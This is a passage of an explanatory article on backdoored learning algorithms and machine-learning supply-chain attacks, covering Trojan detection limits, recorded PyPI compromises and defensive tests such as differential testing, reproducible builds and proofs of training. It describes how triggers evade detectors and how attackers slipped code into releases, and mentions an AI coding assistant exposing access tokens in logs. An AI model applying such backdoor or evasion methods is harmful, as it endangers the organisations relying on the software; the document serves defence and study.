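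Clustering poses further problems because adjusting the inputs requires gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in the input. The cluster number returned by k-means stays the same until a record crosses the boundary between two clusters, and then it jumps. Xu and colleagues limit their method to differentiable models that calculate a numerical score for each class.

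A defender could use the distances to the centroids as scores, but even thousands of example models trained on one data set would be a poor guide to models trained on another. Cluster labels are arbitrary, and another user's data will have different centroids and perhaps a different number of clusters. The trigger may also be a property of the whole data set, such as the size of a cluster, which no single test record can contain.

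Logistic regression meets the condition, so a version of the detector might find poisoned weights in it. In 2019, Xu and colleagues mostly left out models other than neural networks because they knew of no research showing that backdoors affected them. Later poisoning experiments showed that backdoors can affect linear models and decision trees. However, a detector that examines these models' parameters would still miss a change in the prediction code.

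Detection remains difficult even in the neural networks it was designed for. Reese and colleagues describe two main strategies from the IARPA programme, which started in 2020. *Weight analysis* checks a model's parameters for statistical anomalies. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has other models for comparison, but is much less effective on large, complex networks. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from a model's behaviour to find the pattern that activates the Trojan. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but needs far more computation.

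Methods developed for one type of network often failed on another, and the research teams had to work substantially to adapt them from images to language. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models. They also consider completely removing a known Trojan an unsolved problem, since some of the weakness may remain after treatment.

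If a method transfers poorly between two kinds of neural network, there is little reason to expect it to work on k-means, which has no hidden layers whose activity a detector could examine. Weight analysis of the parcel model could examine only the centroids, 2 and 11, which are the same whether or not the prediction code contains a Trojan. Trigger inversion usually searches by making small changes and keeping those that bring the model closer to the unwanted answer. A condition such as "the income ends in 417" gives no sign that the search is getting close, because incomes of 30,416 and 30,418 both lead to an ordinary refusal for the applicant with two missed payments.

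## Recorded compromises of machine-learning software

Geigel's procedure and the proofs assume access to the code, and recorded attacks on software packages show how people have gained it. Python programmers usually install libraries with a program called pip, and most of those libraries come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can upload a package. Whoever can publish under a library's name can put new code on every machine that installs the next version.

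### PyTorch, December 2022

PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, comes in stable releases and in a "nightly" test version. In 2022 the nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own index. An attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI. Pip gave PyPI precedence over the developers' index, so it installed the attacker's package instead. The attacker didn't need access to PyTorch's accounts or source code.

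His package contained an extra program that collected the user's name, the machine's settings, the keys used for remote logins and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It encrypted this data and sent it out inside requests to look up internet addresses. According to PyTorch, the program ran only when a user's code imported triton, which PyTorch does not do by default.

Linux users who installed the nightly version of PyTorch with pip between 25 and 30 December received the false package. The developers learned of it on the afternoon of 30 December, though their announcement doesn't explain who found it or how. They switched to a package with a new name and registered that name on PyPI. The uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022).

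### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes software that finds objects in images with neural networks. It builds its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts in response to events in a code repository. One of these scripts copied the name of a contributor's branch (a separate line of development) into a command, so commands written in the branch name would also run. A researcher reported the flaw in August 2024 and the developers fixed it the same day, but ten days later another change brought it back.

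In December, an outsider proposed two changes to Ultralytics' code from branches whose names contained commands. The commands ran inside the project's build system and tampered with its cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. The next official release then included the attacker's code. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first malicious releases to this cache, so reading the project's source code on GitHub would not have revealed it.

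The attacker altered two of the library's functions, one for downloading files and one for running commands. The altered functions downloaded and ran a program that used the victim's processor to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. According to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), a user of Google Colab, a service for running Python online, reported less than three hours after the release that Google had blocked his account for mining. Others reported processors running at full load, and one user pointed out that the package on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub.

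The first malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. The developers then released another version through the same build system, but it also contained the miner and stayed up for an hour. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* mentions two further releases, the first of which the company said resolved the problem. But the attacker still had an old PyPI token, a long password for uploading packages, which nobody had cancelled. On 7 December the attacker used it to upload two more malicious versions directly, which stayed up for about eight hours. Malicious versions were available for nearly 22 hours in total.

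This case is closer to a code-level Trojan than the PyTorch case because the attacker rewrote functions in the library itself. The attacker could presumably have changed the function that turns the network's output into a label instead, which would not have caused heavy processor use.

### Credential theft in 2026

*GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists six attacks on automated publishing that ended with a malicious release on PyPI. The first was on Ultralytics, and the other five happened between March and May 2026.

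The best documented of the five compromises hit LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to language models from different companies. Corbet (2026), in *The many failures leading to the LiteLLM compromise*, traces it to an earlier attack on the security scanner Trivy. Attackers broke into Trivy's publishing process and used it to obtain LiteLLM's PyPI token. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, warned other developers that day that one version included a file that ran a password-stealing script every time Python started.

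According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload of the malicious LiteLLM versions, and PyPI blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the site and breaks the time down into stages. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically, which explains how so many downloads could happen so quickly. Many of the downloads may have been by automated build systems, so the number of victims is unknown.

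A bug in the malware exposed the attack. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, the bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without it, the malware might have stolen passwords for longer.

In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how they used the GitHub accounts of three engineers. They changed the release process and started a release with one account, approved the release with another, and deleted the records with a third. Geigel recommended dividing jobs between people so that an insider could not act alone, but this safeguard fails when one attacker controls those people's accounts. LiteLLM believes the attackers found the engineers' access tokens in its logs. It had seen Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, include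 such tokens in text that LiteLLM's software could record.

The October version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that it stole passwords and could also load further code from elsewhere. Being able to load more code lets an attacker decide later what to do on each machine.

PyTorch Lightning, which organises the training of neural networks, is closer to a learning algorithm than LiteLLM is. On 30 April 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it 13 minutes apart. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* describes code that stole developers' credentials and used them to publish malicious versions of other projects. Because the project's publishing script had no flaw, Nesbitt attributes the break-in to an old token that leaked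 some other way.

The shortest exposure was in November, when attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. PyPI blocked the first after 31 minutes and the second after about eight, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. At the usual rate of about 287 downloads an hour, the two versions would have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the attackers left the genuine toolkit in place, so it worked as usual while their code ran in the background.

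### How exposed the classical libraries are

None of these attacks targeted a library of classical learners. The nearest case is scikit-learnn, whose name differs by one letter from scikit-learn, the standard Python library for k-means, linear models and decision trees. It was one of a group of more than 900 malicious packages. Vulners' *Malicious code in scikit-learnn (PyPI)* describes their payload as a browser extension that replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses, presumably to redirect payments to the attacker. The genuine scikit-learn was unaffected.

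However, an attacker can change scikit-learn's results without breaking into scikit-learn itself. Code that runs whenever Python starts, like the LiteLLM script, can replace functions in any library the user loads afterwards. The scikit-learn files on disk would still match the official ones, but the running program would use the attacker's version of the prediction function. An organisation that fits only linear models could therefore be at risk from an unrelated package in the same Python installation.

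Nesbitt's survey of publishing scripts gives some idea of how many projects have similar weaknesses. About 56,000 repositories use the standard script for uploading to PyPI, and some 44,000 of them still rely on a stored token. A thief can use a stored token until someone cancels it, whereas the newer method issues tokens that soon expire.

Nesbitt also looked for the flaw that attackers had exploited in elementary-data, another package on his list. In that attack, someone with a two-day-old account posted a comment containing a command. The project's script ran the command, and ten minutes later a malicious version was on PyPI. A free scanner had flagged the faulty line three weeks earlier. Among the packages he scanned, Nesbitt found ten more repositories where a stranger's text might reach a publishing token in this way. The scanner reads only the scripts, so other settings may protect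 some of the ten. The count also excludes every other route, including the leaked token behind the PyTorch Lightning attack.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The closest real parallel to a Trojan with a secret key comes from outside machine learning. In early 2024, two releases of XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing files on Linux, contained a backdoor. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending more than two years earning the maintainer's trust.

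He hid the malicious code in compressed files that looked like test data. PyPI's 2024 analysis cites the case as a warning against accepting such files, because neither people nor automated tools can easily review them. The instructions for unpacking the code were in the archives that Linux distributors download to build the software, but not in the public repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed them.

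On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins also loads the XZ library, which gave the backdoor access to incoming connections. When a connection contained a command signed with the attacker's secret key, the machine ran it. Other logins worked normally. As with the signature check that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe for classifiers, someone with the code but not the key could not trigger the backdoor.

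Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the malicious code in the XZ library after noticing that remote logins on his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to the library and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first of the two malicious releases. Most Linux distributions had not yet included either release in their stable versions.

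Freund found the backdoor by noticing the delay it caused, so he did not need to trigger it. A Trojan that compares one centroid with a threshold would add too little computation for anyone to notice a delay.

### Model files that run code

An attacker can also reach a scikit-learn user through a saved model. A file in Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include function calls, so loading the file can run code before the model has made any prediction. Joblib, which many people use to save scikit-learn models, relies on pickle and has the same weakness.

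Scikit-learn's documentation advises users to load such files only from sources they trust, and describes two alternatives. The skops format lets a user check which types of object a file contains before loading it, and blocks types the user hasn't approved. ONNX stores the model as a series of standard calculations that other software can run without rebuilding the Python objects, but it does not support every scikit-learn model.

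This weakness differs from a Trojan in the algorithm because the library's k-means code can be clean, and the file can contain the correct centroids as well as the malicious instructions. A user who discards the file without loading it and refits the model from the original data never runs those instructions. A user who has already loaded the file can't rely on refitting, because the instructions may have installed a code-level Trojan by replacing the library's prediction function or changing other software on the machine.

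### Whether anyone has used a triggered Trojan

No recorded case appears to involve code that changed a classical learner's results in response to a trigger. The payloads in the package attacks stole credentials, mined cryptocurrency or spread to other projects. They ran when Python started, when a user imported a package or when the library called an altered function, not in response to a pattern in the data. The incidents are good evidence that attackers can replace code in machine-learning software, but they provide no evidence that attackers have done so to change a cluster or a label.

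How much this absence means depends on how likely such an attack is to become public. Suppose attackers had planted ten triggered Trojans in learners. If each had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If each had a 5 percent chance, the chance that none did would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

The lower figure seems more realistic, given how the recorded attacks were discovered. Users noticed busy processors, crashing machines and slow logins, which were side effects of the payload. The altered loan program would cause none of these when it approved one applicant with an income of 30,417.

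In 2026, a harmless update to Ultralytics' software changed how the library calculates accuracy scores. A user saw one score fall from 0.674 to 0.658 with the same model and data, and confirmed the cause by running both versions, according to a comment on Ultralytics' *New Release*. He could see the difference because it affected all his validation runs. If the change had affected only inputs with a rare trigger, both versions would almost certainly have given him the same scores.

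Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Stolen credentials are useful whoever the victim is, and one attack can collect them from thousands of organisations. An analysis cited by Help Net Security linked a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack on LiteLLM to 2,488 corporate domains. A false label benefits only someone who knows which organisation runs the altered code, can get the right record into that organisation's data and gains from the result. The Trojan also has to stay in place until that record arrives, and PyPI blocked several of the 2026 releases within hours. A less noticeable payload might have lasted longer, as the XZ backdoor did.

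An employee who handles an organisation's own software would be better placed to carry out such an attack, because they would know what the predictions decide and could wait months for a suitable record. But package registries and security companies would not document an attack on a bank's private loan program. The bank might not discover the attack, or might treat it as ordinary fraud and never publish the details.

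## Tests that could reveal an altered algorithm

A bank that suspects its loan program can check it without waiting for an incident. It can run the program on test records, repeat the calculations, compare the results with those of other software, or examine the code.

### How often random tests hit a trigger

Suppose the bank runs the program on randomly chosen records. If a fraction p of such records contains the trigger, the probability that n independent tests include at least one of them is

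1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Running 10,000 tests gives about a 63 percent chance of hitting a trigger that matches one record in 10,000, and running 30,000 gives about a 95 percent chance. If a trigger depends on 32 exact bits, each test has a 2⁻³² chance of hitting it, or about one in 4.3 billion. A million tests would then have a 0.02 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent would take about 13 billion tests.

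The real chance of discovery is lower, because a hit helps only if the tester notices a wrong answer. If the Trojan always returns "approve" and half of the applicants qualify anyway, only half of the hits change the result. With p at one in 10,000, 10,000 tests have a 63 percent chance of at least one hit but only a 39 percent chance of producing a wrong answer. The formula also holds only if the test records resemble the ones the attacker will use, and old applications may never contain the combination he chose.

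If a clustering Trojan responds to the position of a centroid, each test requires a complete run on a new data set. If the trigger is a digital signature, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no efficient search can find it without inspecting the code.

### Recalculating the answer

With a linear model, a tester can recalculate any score from the saved coefficients. As with the spam filter, this exposes a condition in the prediction code only if the record contains the trigger. A bank investigating possible fraud should therefore recalculate the decisions it doubts, such as loans that went unpaid from the first month, rather than a fresh random sample. It could also recalculate every decision before paying out, since a sum of three terms takes almost no computation. The trigger's rarity would then not matter, because the bank would check every record that set off the Trojan.

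The second calculation has to start from the original application and end with the decision the bank sends. If altered preprocessing code has set the missed payments to zero, a check that starts from the processed record gives the same wrong answer as the program. If altered post-processing code logs the right score but sends the wrong decision, a check of the logged scores doesn't detect the error.

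Recalculating scores can't reveal tampered parameters, but for k-means the tester can check the parameters directly. In a finished clustering, each centroid is the mean of its points, and each point belongs to the nearest centroid. The altered centroid of 5 in the earlier parcel example fails this check, because the mean of the three light parcels is 2. Some programs stop slightly before the centroids settle, so the tester has to allow for a small difference between each centroid and the mean of its points.

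An attacker who alters only the choice of starting centroids can pass both parts of this check. Suppose k-means has to sort parcels of 1, 2, 11, 12, 21 and 22 kg into three groups. The best grouping is the three obvious pairs, with a total squared distance of 1.5. If the altered code always starts from 1, 2 and 11, the program ends with centroids at 1, 2 and 16.5. Each centroid is the mean of its points, and each point is assigned to its nearest centroid, but the total squared distance is 101.

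A tester can find the better grouping by running clean code from many starting points. The poor grouping wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the program, because a clean program that picks three of the six parcels at random as starting centres also ends with a total of 101 in 4 of the 20 possible draws.

### Comparing independent implementations

In *differential testing*, software engineers run the suspect code and a *reference implementation*, an independently written version of the same algorithm, on the same data and compare the results. This could reveal changes to training as well as prediction, but it works well only if unaltered versions agree.

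In *Differential testing for machine learning*, Herbold and Tunkel (2022) compared versions of the same classification algorithms from four libraries: scikit-learn, Weka, Spark MLlib and Caret, a common interface to many R packages. They first listed the algorithms that several libraries offer, then read the documentation to find settings that should make the versions behave alike.

This was difficult because the default settings never matched across all versions of an algorithm, and for decision trees Herbold and Tunkel found no matching settings at all. Even settings with the same purpose can work differently. For example, one of scikit-learn's logistic regression programs takes the inverse of the penalty's strength, while the other libraries take the strength itself.

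They found 87 pairs of programs that should have given the same results. They trained both programs in each pair on half of a data set and compared their answers on each half separately. Repeating this for four small data sets, two of them artificial, gave 696 comparisons. The data had two classes and posed no special numerical difficulties.

In 65.6 percent of the comparisons, the two programs gave at least one record a different label. The difference was statistically significant in 9.6 percent, and Herbold and Tunkel estimate that chance explains about half of those cases. Scores differed by at least 0.001 in 72.4 percent of the 432 comparisons where both programs produced them.

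Some of these differences may come from bugs, but Herbold and Tunkel couldn't separate bugs from legitimate design choices without a detailed study of the source code. A defender would have the same problem, because a Trojan that changes one label would be hard to notice among ordinary differences between libraries, and an innocent difference could look like tampering.

Counting only significant differences reduces false alarms but misses small changes. Suppose the reference program approves 50 of 100 test applicants. Under a standard chi-squared test at the 5 percent level, the suspect program would have to approve at least 64 for the difference to be significant. Herbold and Tunkel also expect a lenient comparison to miss bugs that affect only a little data.

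Agreement varied by algorithm. Scikit-learn and Weka gave equal results for two kinds of support vector machine with curved boundaries. For the linear kind, no two programs gave exactly the same results, although the problem nearly always has only one best answer. Herbold and Tunkel did not test clustering, but they expect exact agreement to be just as rare there.

Much of this disagreement arises because each library trains its own model. To test the prediction code alone, the bank could load the same saved weights into both programs. Their scores should then match except for rounding differences, so a single contradictory label would stand out.

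To test training, the bank could compare its installed library with a clean copy of the same version, using the same data, settings and random seed (the starting value of the random number generator). When Herbold and Tunkel repeated runs of the same program with a fixed seed, they saw no differences in labels or scores. Any difference between the two copies' results would therefore need an explanation. But if both copies came from a compromised source, they would contain the same Trojan.

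### Changing the input in a predictable way

In *metamorphic testing*, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. This requires neither a second implementation nor a known correct answer. For example, doubling every number in a list must double its standard deviation, so a program that gives 4 for the original list and 7 for the doubled one has a fault.

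Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) tested two classifiers in Weka this way in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*. The first, k-nearest neighbours, gives a record the most common label among the k training records closest to it. The second, naive Bayes, estimates how likely each label is from each feature separately and combines the results. They defined 11 rules for these classifiers. For instance, reordering the columns should not change the predicted label, and neither should duplicating the training records that have that label.

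Tests of the nearest-neighbour program found no violation of any rule that a correct version must obey, but the program did break some rules that a correct version need not obey. When several labels tied, Weka chose the first one on its list, so reordering the labels could change the answer. The naive Bayes program had real defects. It rounded values too coarsely, and it could choose a label that never appeared in the training data.

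Xie and colleagues then planted faults by making small random changes to the code, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another. They had 24 usable faulty versions of the nearest-neighbour program and 26 of naive Bayes, and tested each with 300 random data sets. The rules exposed 19 of the faulty nearest-neighbour versions and 20 of the naive Bayes ones. Seven of the 11 missed faults could not have affected these tests, for example because the changed line never ran. The tests caught 39 of the other 43 faults, or about 91 percent.

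Ordinary accuracy tests were much less reliable. In one faulty nearest-neighbour program, the distance calculation overwrote a running total instead of adding to it. Six of the rules exposed the fault, but the program still mislabelled only 1.55 percent of records on the easiest data, compared with 0.06 percent for the original. Five faulty versions of naive Bayes had the same error rate as the original, 0.07 percent.

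These results don't carry over directly to Trojans, because the planted faults were not designed to activate only on rare inputs. Even the least visible fault that the tests caught broke one of the rules in 0.74 percent of the tests. If a trigger matches one test input in 10,000, 300 random inputs have only about a 3 percent chance of including a match.

However, changing the data can set off a trigger that ordinary data would not. In the sensor example, the altered k-means code changes the label of one record if the lower centroid is above 1.5. If the tester adds 100 to every ordinary reading, the centroids move from 0 and 30 to 100 and 130. The groups should stay the same, as should any labels that depend only on the groups. But the altered program changes the label of the chosen record, even though the data contains none of the attacker's 25 added readings.

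This test would miss a trigger based on the distance between the centroids, which stays at 30. Multiplying every reading by 10 would increase the distance to 300 and could expose that trigger. Neither change would expose a trigger based on the ratio of two distances. The tester also has to shift or scale the starting centres in the same way as the data.

### Checking the code and how it was built

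None of these tests can find a payload that steals files and leaves every answer correct. To find one, a defender has to examine the code or monitor what else the program does.

Reviewers can narrow down the code they need to read by recording which lines run during testing. If a payload runs only on a rare trigger, the tests probably won't execute it, so reviewers can start with the lines that didn't run. But unaltered programs also contain many lines that tests don't reach, such as those that handle errors. An attacker can also avoid leaving an unexecuted line by building the trigger condition into a formula that runs every time.

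A review of the source code helps only if the installed program was built from that source. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed a package since the developer signed it, but not that the package was clean when it was signed. In the Ultralytics attack, the project's own build system produced the first malicious releases, so they could have carried a valid official signature.

*Reproducible builds* address this problem. Developers remove variations such as timestamps, so that anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Several people can then build the package separately and compare their copies with the published one. If an attacker had added code during the official build, the published file would not match. The comparison would not reveal a Trojan in the source, because every copy would contain it.

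Independent builders can also be deceived if they all use the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His altered compiler added a backdoor to the Unix login program when compiling it. When it compiled the compiler's own clean source code, it altered the new compiler to do both of these things.

Once Thompson had such a compiler, he could remove the alterations from its source code. Nobody who read the source of either program would find anything wrong, and recompiling the compiler would reproduce the problem.

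*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes how to detect this attack using a second compiler. The tester first checks that the suspect compiler produces an exact copy of itself from its source code.

The tester then compiles the same source with the second compiler, which produces a new compiler. Its file will differ from the suspect one because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave as the source specifies. The tester therefore uses it to compile the source once more. The resulting file is identical to the suspect compiler, bit for bit, unless the suspect compiler adds hidden code.

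The second compiler must translate this source correctly and must not contain the same Trojan, but it can have other faults. Both compilations must also be repeatable. A match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check the source for malicious code.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A customer who pays another company to train a model may never see the training code. If the company can share the data with a trusted auditor, the auditor can repeat the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) tested this on one pass of logistic regression over about 262,000 records with 1,024 features. Training and auditing together took 7 seconds and required 106 kilobytes of storage.

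If the data must stay secret, the company can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a string that fixes the data and the model without revealing them, so it can't swap them later. It then proves that the agreed training algorithm produces the committed model from the committed data. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents such a proof for XGBoost, so the approach also works for decision trees.

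In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), training a logistic regression to separate handwritten zeros from other digits took less than 20 seconds, but verification took hours.

In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues reduced the work required by checking the finished model instead of every training step. On two 16-core servers, their proof for logistic regression took 13 minutes for 30,162 records with 44 features, and the two sides exchanged 4.3 gigabytes. The slowest case, with 246,013 records and 121 features, took 4.9 hours. A data set of about a million records with 19 features required the most communication, 203 gigabytes.

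Their method measures how far the weights w can be from the best possible weights w*. Training minimises a loss L that includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. At the best weights, the gradient of L, which shows how the loss changes as each weight changes, is zero. Elsewhere,

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ.

Suppose a spam filter has the best weights, including a weight of 0 for a nonsense word that never appears in the training messages. An attacker changes this weight to −3. With λ = 0.25, the penalty contributes 0.25 × (−3) = −0.75 to the gradient and the messages contribute nothing. The bound is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, which is exactly how far the attacker moved the weights. For the honestly trained models that Tan and colleagues tested, the bound was below 0.01, so this change would stand out. An auditor who has the data can do the same calculation without any cryptography.

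The proof doesn't protect against poisoned data. If mislabelled spam messages have given the nonsense word a negative weight, the proof still succeeds, because the company trained correctly on the committed data. The more recent *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) also certifies models only relative to a committed data set.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* combines a proof of training for linear and logistic regression with a check that every training record belongs to a set that a bank has authorised. This would stop the company from adding its own records, but it wouldn't detect false records that the bank had already accepted.

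Proofs that follow the training step by step have another weakness if the company chooses the random seed. The company can train many models with different seeds, keep one that gives a particular applicant the label it wants, and then truthfully prove that the algorithm produced this model. If one seed in 1,000 changes that applicant's label, the formula for random testing gives the company about a 63 percent chance of finding such a seed in 1,000 tries.

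Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 logistic regressions with different seeds on each of five data sets. They counted a prediction as confident if its probability was below 0.45 or above 0.55. Depending on the data set, between 1.5 and 13.5 percent of the confident predictions changed under at least one seed. No single seed necessarily changed them all, but an attacker might need to change only one prediction. The customer could choose the seed, but a company with many customers would then have to retrain the model for each of them.

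Checking the distance to the best weights reduces this freedom. When Tan and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights within 0.01 of the best ones, none changed a confident prediction, but 10 to 16 percent of borderline predictions could still change. The check also wouldn't detect the tampered random features described by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues if it took those features as given. Honest training would find the best weights for them, so the bound on the distance would be small.

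A proof of training also doesn't cover the program that later uses the model. A company could prove that its weights are correct and still run prediction code that approves every applicant whose income ends in 417. Separate cryptographic proofs can cover predictions, but the bank would need one for each loan decision.

The table shows how these checks apply when an attacker has altered one part of a learner. Checks that compare labels or scores work only on data that contains the trigger.

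| Altered part | Checks that can catch it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction routine | Recalculating the triggered record from the saved parameters; running it through a clean copy of the program; source review | Refitting the model; checking the centroids; a proof of training |
| Training routine | Comparing the centroids with the means of their points; checking the gradient; refitting with clean code; a proof of training | Recalculating scores from the saved parameters |
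| Random draw | Repeating the draw with clean code and a seed chosen by the user; trying many starting centres in k-means; reviewing the sampling code | Recalculating scores; checking the centroids; a proof of training if the trainer chooses the seed |
| Post-processing step | Recalculating from the original record and comparing the result with the decision sent out; source review | Checking the logged scores; a proof of training |
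| Model file with edited parameters | Comparing the file with a trusted original; checking the parameters against the training data | Recalculating scores from the edited parameters; reviewing the library's source code |
| Model file with malicious instructions | Inspecting the file without loading it | Any test of labels or scores, if the instructions leave them unchanged |
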